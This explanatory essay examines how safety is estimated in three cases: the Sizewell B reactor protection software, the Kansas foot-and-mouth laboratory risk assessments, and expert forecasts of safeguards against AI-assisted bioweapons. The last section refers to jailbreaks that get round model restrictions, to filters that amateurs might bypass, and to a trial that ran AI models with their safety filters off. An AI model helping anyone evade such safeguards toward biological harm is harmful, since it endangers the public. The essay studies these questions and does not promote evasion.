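One check, static analysis, examines a program's code without running it. Modern Power Systems' *Atkins to verify Hinkley Point C protection software* reports that the Sizewell B analysts used the tool MALPAS, which helps analysts prove mathematically that code meets its specification. Ward (1993), in *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System*, calls the analysis retrospective, meaning that it began after the programmers had written the code. Tools like MALPAS can handle only part of a programming language, so analysts often have to translate the code first, which is slow and can introduce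 errors.

Static analysis covers the code that programmers write, but the reactor's computers run a binary version stored in memory chips. The software that converts the code into binary may contain faults. *Demonstrating Equivalence of Source Code and PROM Contents* (Pavey and Winsborrow, 1993) describes a largely automated method for showing that the two versions match.

Testers also ran the complete system on simulated emergencies, which took about five minutes each. At that rate, it would take 16 days to run the 4,600 failure-free tests needed to support a claim of 1 failure in 1,000 demands with 99% confidence. A claim of 1 in 10,000 would need 46,000 tests and more than five months. (The 3/p rule gives lower numbers because it is for only 95% confidence.) These figures hold only if the tests are representative and marked correctly, and the tests done before the reactor was licensed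 apparently did not match the real mixture of emergencies.

### From 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000

In 1991 the inspectorate judged that software meeting all its conditions could be credited with failing less than once in 10,000 demands. It did not think anyone could practicably demonstrate a rate of 1 in 100,000. The original requirement for the Primary Protection System was 1 in 10,000, according to *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011). But the industry's experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence.

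Reviewers then re-examined the safety case for the whole plant and found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because they could make a stronger claim for the hard-wired system (1 in 10,000, according to Littlewood and colleagues). The inspectorate accepted the computers on this basis.

A hypothetical plant shows why the backup matters. Suppose common faults, which both systems cover, occur once a year, and rare faults, which only the computers cover, occur once in 10,000 years. If the two systems fail independently, the yearly chance of a fault that neither stops is as follows.

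| Computers fail | Hard-wired system fails | Common fault not stopped | Rare fault not stopped | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 50 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 5 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | About 1 in 100,000 |

A plant with a target of 1 in a million could accept the weaker claim for its computers only if it had a good backup. The assumption that the two systems fail independently is easier to defend when the backup contains no software, although both designs could still be based on the same mistake about what the reactor requires. If the backup had been a second program, Littlewood and colleagues would have credited it with little more than a tenfold improvement.

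### The critics and the reply

While Nuclear Electric was still preparing its case, the British Computer Society sent the inspectorate an open letter. According to The Independent, the society thought a program of 100,000 lines was too long and complex to be completely reliable, and found it unsatisfactory for safety to depend on every item in it. It also saw gaps in the demonstration of safety and suggested upgrading the hard-wired system. Members of the government's nuclear safety advisory committee had similar worries about undetected design faults and the strength of the backup.

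According to Hansard (1993), the inspectorate considered that it was already addressing every safety issue the letter raised, and Nuclear Electric found nothing seriously damaging in it. The reply was a reasonable answer to a list of suggestions, but it did not explain how the evidence led to a failure probability of 1 in 10,000.

Other critics accepted a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 but wanted more confidence in it. They argued for tests that matched the real mix of emergencies, which would measure the probability directly. The assessors thought the production evidence, code analysis and existing tests were already enough. Littlewood and colleagues concluded that there seemed to be no objective way to settle the disagreement, because there was no rule for how much confidence a safety case needed.

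The critics were right about the original figure, because the experts could not agree on it either. The figure of 1 in 1,000 has better support. Testers ran the representative tests after the reactor was licensed, and Bishop and colleagues report that the results supported this figure with high confidence. It would have been better to run the tests before licensing. Preparing realistic simulations takes time, but a few weeks of testing is a small burden for a power station.

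### Finding faults and estimating probabilities

The assessors had to look for faults and estimate how often the system would fail, which are quite different jobs. Strigini (1996), in *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits*, used research in psychology to argue that experts are much better at finding faults than at estimating failure rates. They have seen many flawed designs and recognise the signs, although they may overlook an unfamiliar flaw or something missing. Littlewood and colleagues cite some data from Sizewell B showing that experts can be very effective at finding faults by reading code.

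According to Strigini, an expert's intuition about probabilities is reliable only if the expert has experience of many similar cases, feedback on whether earlier judgements were right, and evidence relevant to the answer. To judge reliably that a program will fail once in 10,000 demands, an engineer would need to have seen many comparable programs with known failure rates of about that size. Hardly anyone has, because protection systems are rarely called on and seldom fail. Strigini therefore thought it more reasonable to trust an expert who says that a system will miss a very demanding target, because that expert has probably seen projects fail.

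His evidence was a selection of psychology experiments, and he acknowledged that most came from the pessimistic side of the debate. Engineers might do better in their own field, but that would also need evidence. Even if good engineers inspect a system and find no faults, they cannot tell from the inspection whether undetected faults will cause failure once in 1,000 demands or once in 10,000.

### How doubt limits a claim

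Bishop and colleagues recall an argument that people seemed to make at one stage of the Sizewell B discussions. Because they were reasonably confident that the system's probability of failure was 1 in 10,000, they would claim only 1 in 1,000 and treat that as certain. Bishop and colleagues worked out when this reasoning is justified.

Suppose an assessor has doubt x that the failure probability is at most y, and so has confidence 1 − x that it is. The assessor is not willing to say anything more. The chance of failure on the next demand is an average over all the failure probabilities that the assessor considers possible. A cautious calculation takes the worst average that fits the assessor's statement. If the claim is true, the failure probability may be as high as y. If it is false, the failure probability may be as high as 1, meaning that the system never works. The worst average is therefore

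(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + (1 − x)y.

For an assessor who is 95% sure of 1 in 10,000, this gives

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0001 = 0.0501,

or about 1 in 20. Almost all of this comes from the 5% doubt. Even an assessor who was 95% sure that the system was perfect could claim no better than 1 in 20. To get from 1 in 10,000 to a safe claim of 1 in 1,000, the assessor would need 99.91% confidence. Bishop and colleagues found no clear record of how confident anyone at Sizewell B was, but it is hard to believe that experts who could not agree on the figure were as confident as that.

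### Evidence that improves the bound

An obvious objection is that nobody believes a carefully built system might fail every time. The objection is fair, and a few successful tests are enough to answer it. After n tests without a failure, the worst case becomes a failure probability z that is high enough to matter but low enough to have escaped the tests. Each possibility now counts in proportion to its chance of passing all n tests, so the bound is the largest value that any z can give to

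[(1 − x)y(1 − y)ⁿ + xz(1 − z)ⁿ] / [(1 − x)(1 − y)ⁿ + x(1 − z)ⁿ].

The table applies this formula to a claim of 1 in 10,000, for an assessor who was 95% sure of it before the tests and for one who was 50% sure.

| Tests without failure | Bound if 95% sure beforehand | Bound if 50% sure beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 2 |
| 10 | 1 in 520 | 1 in 38 |
| 100 | 1 in 3,500 | 1 in 350 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 8,400 | 1 in 2,600 |
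| 10,000 | 1 in 9,800 | 1 in 7,800 |

The more confident assessor needs about 20 successful tests to support a figure of 1 in 1,000, and the less confident one needs about 300. At five minutes a test, 300 would take little more than a day. Sizewell B's figure of 1 in 1,000 was therefore easy to support for anyone who already had reasonable grounds for believing in 1 in 10,000. The weak point is the argument's reliance on the assessor's starting confidence, which is the kind of number Strigini distrusted.

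Adding a separate line of argument to the safety case should reduce x directly, but Littlewood and colleagues found no accepted way to calculate the reduction, especially when the arguments share assumptions.

The bound never falls below the original y, however many tests the system passes. This is too cautious, since most experts would become more optimistic after a very long run of successes. Bishop and colleagues removed this limit by letting the assessor state a probability that the program contains no faults. If the 95% confidence includes a 50% chance of perfection, 10,000 successful tests bring the bound down to about 1 in 37,000. An assessor could defend such a belief more easily for a very simple system supported by mathematical proofs than for a program of 100,000 lines.

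The bound applies only to the next demand. An assessor who wants the probability that the system will work on every demand in a reactor's lifetime has to find the worst case again, because it will usually be different. Zhao and colleagues later extended the method to tests that include a few failures.

### British practice today

British regulators kept the two-part approach after Sizewell B. Their Safety Assessment Principles, reissued in 2006, require a team independent of the suppliers to check the final software completely, preferably by different methods, and an independent assessment of the test programme. If the production process has weaknesses, the developer must compensate with measures that target them. British guidance also kept 1 in 10,000 as the best justifiable claim for a computer-based safety system, while allowing for better techniques.

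Inspectors are now applying this approach to Hinkley Point C, two reactors under construction in Somerset. In March 2024 the Office for Nuclear Regulation (2024), the inspectorate's successor, visited the German site where engineers were testing the protection system, and noted that testing is a significant part of the safety justification. Atkins, an engineering company, has a contract to analyse the software with MALPAS. EDF Energy's *I&C tools, development process and substantiation* shows that the design also keeps a non-computerised safety system.

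The Office for Nuclear Regulation does not require perfect production evidence. When it assessed another reactor design, the UK HPR1000, the developer had identified significant shortfalls in how its computer platform was produced. The regulator accepted a programme of work to address them, and judged that a hardware-based secondary system made the defences different enough from one another.

British guidance remains weaker on how to turn this evidence into a number. Around the time of the 1998 report, some members of the study group suggested requiring developers to be "as confident as reasonably practicable", to match the existing rule that risks be as low as reasonably practicable. Regulators had not adopted the idea when Bishop and colleagues wrote. A later research report for the Office for Nuclear Regulation found a lack of guidance on producing realistic software failure rates for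 whole-plant risk calculations. If analysts combine deliberately pessimistic rates for software with realistic rates for pumps and valves, software can wrongly appear to be the plant's biggest danger.

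## Containment at the US laboratory for foot-and-mouth disease

A laboratory that handles dangerous viruses depends as much on its staff as on its equipment. Testers at Sizewell B could run a simulated emergency every five minutes, but no one can reproduce a tired worker's mistakes thousands of times or release a virus among farm animals to see whether it spreads.

The United States faced this problem when it planned the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility in Manhattan, Kansas. One of the laboratory's main subjects would be foot-and-mouth disease, which spreads very easily among cattle, pigs and other cloven-hoofed animals. The disease rarely infects people, but an outbreak can badly damage a country's meat trade. According to the National Academies, the United States has been free of the disease since 1929 and has barred research on it from the mainland since 1937. From 1954 scientists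 studied the virus on Plum Island, nearly two miles off the tip of Long Island. The new laboratory would replace the one there and have more than twice the floor space, but it would be in a major cattle-raising region.

The Department of Homeland Security chose the Kansas site in January 2009 because it believed containment had improved enough to make work on foot-and-mouth disease safe on the mainland. GAO, the auditor that had examined the Patriot claims, doubted the department's analysis. Congress then ordered the department to assess the risk at the site, required the National Research Council, the operating arm of the Academies, to review the assessment, and withheld the construction money until both were finished. The reviewers could evaluate the department's risk estimate, but their instructions did not allow them to produce their own or to say whether Kansas was a good choice.

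The department paid for the review, but Congress chose the reviewer. The 13 members of the first committee included virologists, vets, engineers and biosafety consultants. They also advised the department on its plans before judging the result, which made them less detached but improved the work. The department had planned to study almost nothing but airborne foot-and-mouth virus. The committee persuaded it to add other viruses, waste, and contaminated objects such as boots and clothing, because recent laboratory escapes had happened in these ways.

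### How the department built its estimate

The calculation has four stages. Analysts estimate how often virus escapes and how much, whether it reaches and infects an animal, how far the outbreak spreads, and what it costs.

For the first stage, the department's second assessment, in 2012, used event trees like those in the *Reactor Safety Study*. Its analysts listed 142 events that could lead to a release. They followed the virus out of the building by four routes: air, liquid waste, solid waste, and transfer on or in a worker's body. If M is the amount of virus available at the start, and f₁, f₂ and so on are the fractions that get past each barrier on the way out, the amount released is

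M × f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ.

In a hypothetical example, a room's air contains 10 million infectious units of virus and leaves through two filters. Each filter lets through 1 unit in 1,000 when it works and every unit when it fails. Each fails 1 time in 100, independently of the other.

| State of the filters | Probability | Units released |
|---|---|---|
| Both work | 98% | 10 |
| One fails | 2% | 10,000 |
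| Both fail | 0.01% | 10 million |

Real equipment can also work badly without failing completely. If 5% of the virus leaks past one filter's seal, 500 units escape, and the monitors may not detect the leak. The department's trees apparently left out such partial failures, according to the National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2012).

The later stages used simulations of the weather, animal movements and the economy. These suggested that cattle close to the laboratory were a bigger concern than virus carried long distances on the wind. The size of the outbreak depended heavily on how fast the authorities responded. In its first assessment, in 2010, the department assumed that the authorities could cull 120 to 720 herds a day. The committee did not believe that they could find and cull infected herds so quickly, and slower culling would mean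 a larger and costlier outbreak.

### Adding up fifty years

The department described the risk as "extremely low" compared with the risk of the disease arriving from elsewhere, but it had not estimated that other risk, so the comparison meant little. It had also not added up its own figures over the laboratory's expected 50-year life. The National Research Council's *Evaluation of a Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2010) did so and found a nearly 70% chance that the virus would escape and cause an infection outside, at a cost of $9 billion to $50 billion.

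If the yearly chance q of such an escape stays constant, the chance of at least one in 50 years is 1 − (1 − q)⁵⁰. For that chance to be 70%, q must be 2.4%, or about 1 in 42.

The 70% follows from the department's numbers and is not the committee's own estimate. The committee did not trust those numbers and thought they could well be too low. For example, the department had ignored the cleaning of large animals' pens, which throws virus into the air. It had also overlooked the university's veterinary college nearby, where sick animals come for treatment. For cost and practical reasons, the designers had left out the second set of high-efficiency air filters that national guidelines strongly recommended.

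### From 70% to 0.11%

Congress ordered a revised assessment and again withheld the money until the National Research Council had reviewed it. The department delivered the revised assessment in February 2012, with a very different result.

| | 2010 assessment | 2012 assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Chance over 50 years | Nearly 70% | 0.11% |
| Chance per year | 2.4% (1 in 42) | 0.002% (1 in 46,000) |
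| Average damage per year, at $9 billion to $50 billion an outbreak | $210 million to $1.2 billion | $200,000 to $1.1 million |
| Most likely causes | Contaminated objects and workers without respirators | Earthquakes and tornadoes |

The estimated yearly chance had fallen by a factor of about 1,100. KCUR's *Report Slams NBAF Risk Assessment* (2012) put the cost of the laboratory at $1.14 billion. The average yearly damage could be as much as that cost under the first estimate but would be trivial under the second.

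The two percentages may not measure exactly the same thing. The 2010 figure is the chance of an infection outside the laboratory. The National Research Council described the 2012 figure as the chance of an accidental release, but a press release reproduced in Lab Manager's *DHS Report on Risks of Proposed Kansas Biocontainment Lab Still Technically Inadequate* describes it as the chance of a release that leads to infection. If the 2012 figure covers every release, the true gap is wider, because some releases would cause no infection.

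The gap is widest for everyday accidents. The department calculated that earthquakes and tornadoes were about 20 times more likely to release the virus than all everyday accidents combined, which puts the chance of an accidental release in normal operation at about 1 in 970,000 a year. The 2010 figure of 1 in 42 came from contaminated objects and unprotected workers, so the estimate for everyday accidents fell by a factor of about 23,000.

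Neither percentage includes the deadliest viruses the laboratory would work on, Hendra and Nipah, which can kill people and have no treatment. For these viruses, the department considered only the special risks of handling infected large animals. The National Research Council pointed out that this approach assumes all other work in the most secure part of the building is free of risk.

### What a better design can explain

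The best argument for the lower figure is that the laboratory's design had changed. The architects had completed 65% of the design by 2012, and the drawings included a hardened zone meant to withstand winds of 228 miles per hour. The second committee thought the design looked sound and accepted that it might explain some of the reduction. It also warned that a poor risk assessment did not mean the building was poor.

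But the assessment did not clearly include the improvements. For instance, the analysts left out of the tornado calculation much of the strength that the designers had added, and the omitted strength cannot have lowered the result.

One change in working rules lowered the estimate, because the department now assumed that anyone handling infected animals would always wear a respirator. Work without respirators had contributed about half of the 70% risk. Eliminating that half would reduce the yearly chance from 2.4% to 1.2%, and the chance over 50 years to 45%. That halves the yearly chance, so better equipment, other new rules or different assumptions must account for the remaining factor of about 550.

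The respirator rule is another reason to doubt the 70%. The idea that workers carry the virus out in their noses came from experiments published in 1969 and 1970. Later experiments at Plum Island and at Pirbright, a British laboratory, found that showering and changing clothes were enough to stop workers infecting other animals, at least with a couple of strains. Other foot-and-mouth laboratories had considered respirators and decided they were unnecessary. If they were right, the 2010 assessment exaggerated one of its two largest risks, and the department took credit in 2012 for removing that risk.

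### Human error and favourable inputs

In 2010 the department and the first committee agreed that human error was the most likely cause of an escape. In the second assessment, the department reversed this conclusion, mainly by using very low error rates. On at least one route, it assumed that its staff would make several times fewer mistakes than similarly skilled workers in similar laboratories. It gave little reason for this assumption, and its error rates did not appear to come from published research or experience.

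If, hypothetically, 100 people each left the containment area twice a day for 250 days a year, they would make 50,000 exits a year. For normal operation to cause a release only once in 970,000 years, fewer than 1 exit in 48 billion could cause one, even if nothing else in the laboratory ever went wrong. At the 2010 rate, about 1 exit in 2 million could cause a release. The second committee found such tiny risks out of line with experience of most complex modern industrial systems.

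The committee could not check hundreds of inputs in the time it had, so it examined a sample. The department had called its values conservative, but several favoured the laboratory:

| Input | Department's value | Evidence cited by the committee |
|---|---|---|
| Virus in a spilled sample, in infectious units per millilitre | 36,000 | Usually 100,000 to 10 million, sometimes 100 million |
| Respirators that fail | 2.5% | About 25% when the fit is poor |
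| Mistakes by staff | Several times fewer than elsewhere, on at least one route | No good reason for a difference |

The committee said the department's figure for spilled virus was at least 100 times too low. The committee's own range of usual values implies a factor of 3 to 280, so it may have overstated the error. Its criticism of the respirator estimate is stronger. The department took a published failure rate of about 25% and divided it by ten because its rules would require masks to fit. The department also cited a study of workers after Hurricane Katrina, but the failure rate in that study was about 75%.

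These errors matter because the calculation multiplies its inputs. If three inputs on one route are too favourable by factors of 100, 10 and 4, and the risk is proportional to each, the estimate will be 4,000 times too low. The department's errors did not all apply to the same route, and doubling the amount of virus does not always double the chance of infection, but a few optimistic choices are still enough to produce a 1,100-fold gap.

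The department's way of averaging uncertain values could also lower the estimate. Its analysts calculated results for a low, a middle and a high amount of virus, then weighted the results 5%, 90% and 5%. The committee called this method ad hoc and inconsistent with the mathematics of probability. If an uncertain quantity follows a log-normal curve, like most of the data in the *Reactor Safety Study*, and has a 5% chance of exceeding 100 times its middle value, its true average is about 50 times the middle value. The department's weights give about 6 times the middle value because they leave out the most extreme cases.

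### Precautions that fail on the same day

The department treated all events as independent. The second committee thought this could seriously understate the total risk and rank its causes incorrectly. In a laboratory, a single worker, flood or power cut can cause several failures.

Suppose a worker leaves an animal room carrying the virus. Three precautions protect the nearest farm: a change of clothes, a shower, and a rule against visiting livestock for several days. Each fails on average 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, all three precautions fail together on average 1 time in a million.

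Now suppose the worker is exhausted or careless on 2% of occasions, when each precaution fails 40% of the time. On the other 98%, each fails only 0.2% of the time. The average for each precaution is still about 1 in 100, but the chance that all three fail is

0.02 × 0.4³ + 0.98 × 0.002³ = 0.00128,

or about 1 in 780. This is roughly 1,300 times higher than the independent figure, so the assumption of independence could account for the whole gap between the two assessments. A supervisor who recorded each kind of lapse separately would see the same averages in both cases and could not tell them apart.

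Nobody knows how strongly real lapses in this laboratory would be linked to one another. Plum Island had decades of relevant experience, and the department ran another high-security laboratory. The committee thought the department should have drawn on both for its plans and training, and should have looked for data on mistakes in similar research laboratories.

### Errors that made the laboratory look worse

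Some of the department's other mistakes overstated the risk from the laboratory. In its earthquake calculation, the department used slow ground shaking, with a period of one second, although a low building is more vulnerable to faster shaking. This overstated the likelihood of the hazard by a factor of perhaps 20. The department also took little account of the building's strength, which may have exaggerated the chance of an earthquake release by several more factors of ten. For tornadoes, it assumed that all the available virus would escape once the wind reached about 260 miles per hour, without calculating how the structure would behave.

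The second committee's criticism is more credible because it reported these errors, which reviewers who only wanted to stop the project would have had little reason to mention. Correcting them would lower the total, but correcting the errors about staff would raise it, and the National Research Council gave no corrected figure. It concluded that the assessment was "technically inadequate in critical respects" and an insufficient basis for judging the risk.

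The 2012 assessment ranked the causes in the wrong order, which was a serious fault in itself. Even critics of the *Reactor Safety Study* thought its method could help engineers find weak points, but a manager who relied on the 2012 assessment would worry about earthquakes in a region that has few, and might spend too little on training.

### The record of escapes

Few laboratories are similar enough to test either estimate, but Plum Island's record offers a comparison. In 1978 foot-and-mouth virus escaped from the laboratory building there and infected cattle in pens outside, but it did not reach the mainland. This was the only known escape in the 56 years from 1954 to 2010, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the true rate of about 1 in 2,200 to 1 in 10 a year. For the 2012 figure to be right, the Kansas laboratory would have to be about 800 times safer than Plum Island's average,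 and 20 times safer than the lowest rate in that range.

The comparison is rough. Plum Island was an older laboratory, and keeping cattle outdoors beside it made an infection more likely. The outdoor cattle also made an escape easier to notice, so other escapes may have gone undetected after the practice stopped.

In 2007, foot-and-mouth disease broke out on farms near the Pirbright site, which housed a government-funded research institute and a vaccine manufacturer. Investigators concluded that live virus had probably leaked into the soil from old, damaged drains, and that vehicles had then carried contaminated mud off the site. The organisations involved had known the drains needed work but had not replaced them.

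A cracked drain still carries most of its contents to the treatment plant, so it is the kind of partial failure missing from the department's event trees. The second committee found that the trees also omitted leaks outside the containment area. The department had therefore left out the kind of fault that probably caused the virus's best-known recent escape, at Pirbright five years earlier. The committee warned that its figures would hold only if the laboratory had enough money for maintenance throughout its life.

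Human error has also caused containment failures at other laboratories. In 2003 and 2004, laboratory workers in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing caught SARS after failures to follow safe procedures, and in Beijing the disease spread to people outside the laboratory. These cases make it hard to believe an estimate that assumes almost no human error, although they do not give a rate for Kansas because the viruses, the work and the buildings were different.

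The chance of an escape in 50 years is about 9% if the new laboratory is 10 times safer than Plum Island's average, and about 1% if it is 100 times safer. These are rough guesses, but the true chance is probably closer to them than to 70% or 0.11%.

### The decision to build

The government went ahead, and construction of the main laboratory began in 2015. The Department of Agriculture took over responsibility for it and held an opening ceremony in May 2023. The work on Plum Island was due to move there in stages.

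The 2010 law released the construction money 30 days after Congress had received the assessment and the review, whatever the review concluded. Congress responded to the first critical review by demanding another assessment, but the conditions it set in law required only that the experts finish their work, not that they approve the result. The reviews still widened the first assessment and led to a more rigorous method in the second.

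There was also a reasonable case for building the laboratory. Both committees agreed that the country needed such a laboratory to develop vaccines and recognise new diseases. The laboratory on Plum Island was ageing and had only one set of exhaust filters. Canada already worked with the virus on its mainland. Delay was also risky, because the disease could arrive from abroad while the country lacked good facilities to study it.

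These arguments support building a new laboratory more strongly than building it in Kansas. The first committee observed that the chance of a release depends mostly on the laboratory, while the chance that a release starts an outbreak depends largely on the surroundings. Analysts can therefore compare sites without an accurate release rate. If a release in Kansas is ten times more likely to infect livestock than a release on an island, Kansas is ten times riskier at any release rate. Analysts could have estimated that ratio with more confidence than either of the department's percentages.

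Errors in these estimates will be slow to show up in the laboratory's operating record. If the 2010 rate were right, the laboratory would still have a 30% chance of operating for 50 years without an escape that infected animals, so such a record would be only weak evidence against that rate. A single escape of this kind in that time would be strong evidence against the 2012 estimate, which puts the chance of one at about 1 in 900.

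## Forecasts of how well safeguards against AI-assisted bioweapons would work

Forecasters judging safeguards against AI-assisted bioweapons have far less to go on than the assessors of the Kansas laboratory, who had drawings of the building and decades of records from Plum Island. AI developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that block harmful answers. Companies that make DNA to order can check who their customers are and what they are buying. Nobody can stage a real attack to test these safeguards, and no terrorist has yet caused a large epidemic that researchers could study, so researchers have asked people to estimate how much the safeguards would help.

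### A survey of 68 forecasters

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. (LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT.) The institute questioned 46 experts and 22 superforecasters, people who have done unusually well in forecasting tournaments on world politics. The experts included professors of molecular biology and biosecurity researchers at think tanks. Most had doctorates, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

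Everyone estimated the probability that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then estimated it again under various conditions. Thirteen scenarios concerned what AI could do. In one, AI had by early 2026 matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. The institute also asked respondents to suppose that AI had enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to make live influenza virus, and then to add safeguards of two kinds:

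- AI developers would have to keep their most advanced models private, so that outsiders could not run copies of their own, and protect them against jailbreaks, which are requests designed to get round a model's restrictions.
- Major economies would require companies that make DNA and similar molecules to screen their customers and orders.

The institute combined the answers by taking the median, the middle answer when all are put in order.

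| Condition | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best virologists on the test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with both kinds of safeguard | 0.4% |

The 95% confidence intervals in the Forecasting Research Institute's chart of the AI scenarios show how far each median might move with a different sample of experts, but they show little about how much the experts disagree. The disagreement is clearer in a later survey of 77 people, which Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median was 0.3% for nearly the same event, though this survey also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. A quarter of the respondents gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more, so the middle half of the answers covered a 200-fold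 range.

### From two medians to an effectiveness

The 0.4% should be compared with the 1.25%, because both assume that AI has enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The study's abstract and TIME's report on it both put the 0.4% beside the 1.5%, which makes the safeguards look slightly better. With the right pair, the reduction in total risk is

(1.25 − 0.4) / 1.25 = 68%,

and the reduction in the risk that AI added is

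(1.25 − 0.4) / (1.25 − 0.3) = 89%.

The second figure is correct only if the safeguards leave the original 0.3% risk unchanged, but DNA screening would also hinder attackers who don't use AI. If screening cut the original risk from 0.3% to 0.2%, the remaining 0.2 percentage points would come from AI, and the safeguards would have removed 79% of AI's contribution.

The 0.4% applies to the AI developers' measures and DNA screening together, so neither percentage is the effectiveness of either one alone. An 89% reduction could come entirely from one of them, or from each stopping two-thirds of the attacks that got past the other.

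The ratio of two medians may not describe what a typical expert believes, because the expert who gave the median forecast for risk before the safeguards may not be the one who gave it for risk afterwards. Both hypothetical panels below have the same medians as the survey.

| Expert | Risk without safeguards | Risk with safeguards | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel 1, A | 0.1% | 0.09% | 10% |
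| Panel 1, B | 1.25% | 1% | 20% |
| Panel 1, C | 5% | 0.4% | 92% |
| Panel 2, D | 0.42% | 0.4% | 5% |
| Panel 2, E | 1.25% | 0.1% | 92% |
| Panel 2, F | 10% | 0.5% | 95% |

Calculating the reduction from the medians gives 68% for each panel. But the median of the respondents' individual reductions is 20% in the first panel and 92% in the second. It would be better to calculate each respondent's reduction first and then take the median.

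Forecasts that assume a safeguard has been adopted may also reflect what its adoption would indicate, not only what the safeguard would cause. Someone told to assume that major economies have passed screening laws may infer that governments have become more careful about biology in general, and lower the estimate partly for that reason. Similarly, someone told that AI will match virologists by early 2026 may infer that AI is advancing fast in every area, so the 1.5% estimate may include dangers that have little to do with the test.

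### How far to trust the answers

Most of the forecasters did not expect AI to pass the virology test until after 2030. According to TIME, they answered between December 2024 and February 2025, without knowing that SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, was already testing AI models for this ability. SecureBio published its results in April 2025, and the institute concluded that OpenAI's o3 model could match the best virologists.

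TIME concluded in its headline that today's AI could make pandemics five times more likely. Respondents could have misjudged when the result would happen and still been right about its consequences, so their error about dates doesn't prove that the 1.5% estimate was wrong. But those who thought the result was at least five years away may have imagined a much more capable AI than o3.

The later survey gives some reason to think that people overestimate how much a hypothetical event would change their minds. Parry and colleagues began it in August 2025 or later, after o3 had met the condition. If the earlier answers had held, the median should have been near 1.5%, but it was still 0.3%. The comparison is imperfect because superforecasters made up more of the second group and some developers had strengthened their safeguards between the surveys.

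Two of the medians in the first survey also seem inconsistent. The experts put the risk slightly higher if AI matched virologists on a written test than if it had actually enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. An AI that does well on the test might also help trained biologists, or help with other viruses, but most people would surely find the second situation more alarming. However, the second group's median was 1.3% if half of the novices in a laboratory trial succeeded at its main tasks, close to the first group's 1.25%. This suggests that such surveys can give repeatable answers, though these could still be wrong.

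The outcome in 2028 will provide little evidence about which estimate is more accurate, because a year without such an epidemic has a probability of 99.7% on the baseline estimate and 98.5% on the higher one. By the 3/p rule, ruling out a yearly risk of 1.5% would take about 200 years without an epidemic, and the risk would not stay constant for that long.

The respondents may have been judging different safeguards. Some may have pictured filters that stop nearly everyone, while others pictured filters that a patient amateur could get past within a week. They may also have differed on whether suppliers would obey a screening law everywhere or ignore it in some countries. If so, part of their disagreement is about what the safeguards are, and averaging their forecasts cannot resolve it.

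### What AI added in a real laboratory

The safeguards on AI models can only prevent harm that the models would otherwise help to cause. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured part of that help directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in a well-equipped laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 to use the web and the leading AI models of summer 2025, with the safety filters off, and 76 to use the web alone. The three main tasks were to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a type of virus that scientists commonly use to carry genes. These tasks resemble stages in building a virus from its genetic sequence.

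Four people in the AI group completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five in the other group (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial provides little evidence about moderate effects. A 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they found, they had only a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds of success.

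Other results suggest that AI gave a modest advantage. The AI group did better at growing cells (69% against 55%), and a larger share of that group completed each step for 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues added an analysis that pooled all the tasks, and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.6. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

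Hong and colleagues measured one link in the chain from an AI model to an epidemic: a novice's ability to carry out laboratory procedures. The participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, combine the tasks into one project or avoid the police. Nor did the trial measure how well any safeguard works. It does, however, help to show how much there is for AI safeguards to prevent. If AI multiplies the risk by u, a perfect AI safeguard can remove at most a fraction

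1 − 1/u

of the total. If the risk rises in proportion to laboratory success, that is about 30% for the central estimate and 62% for the top of the range. A fivefold increase, like that from 0.3% to 1.5%, would leave up to 80% for the safeguard to remove.

These limits apply only to novices using mid-2025 models. AI models have since improved, and people are learning to use them better. The participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to the models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was one of the trial's two funders. It was consulted on the design but had no authority over it. The researchers also registered their main measure of success in advance, which would have made it hard to change after seeing the results.

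The trial also gave forecasters a rare chance to check their predictions. The median forecaster in Parry and colleagues' survey expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group to succeed. Superforecasters came closest, with 16% and 8%, and virologists were furthest off, with 40% and 30%. Forecasters in the first survey underestimated how soon AI would match experts on a written test, while those in the second overestimated how much it would help novices in the lab. Correcting for general optimism or pessimism about AI would not fix both errors.

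Among the 65 people who answered again after learning the results, the median estimate of the outbreak risk fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%, and 30 did not change their estimates at all. Such small changes are reasonable if they thought laboratory skill was only one of several obstacles. They also gave estimates for the case where a future trial found a 25% success rate with AI and 5% without, and the median rose only to 0.7%.

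### Splitting the risk into steps

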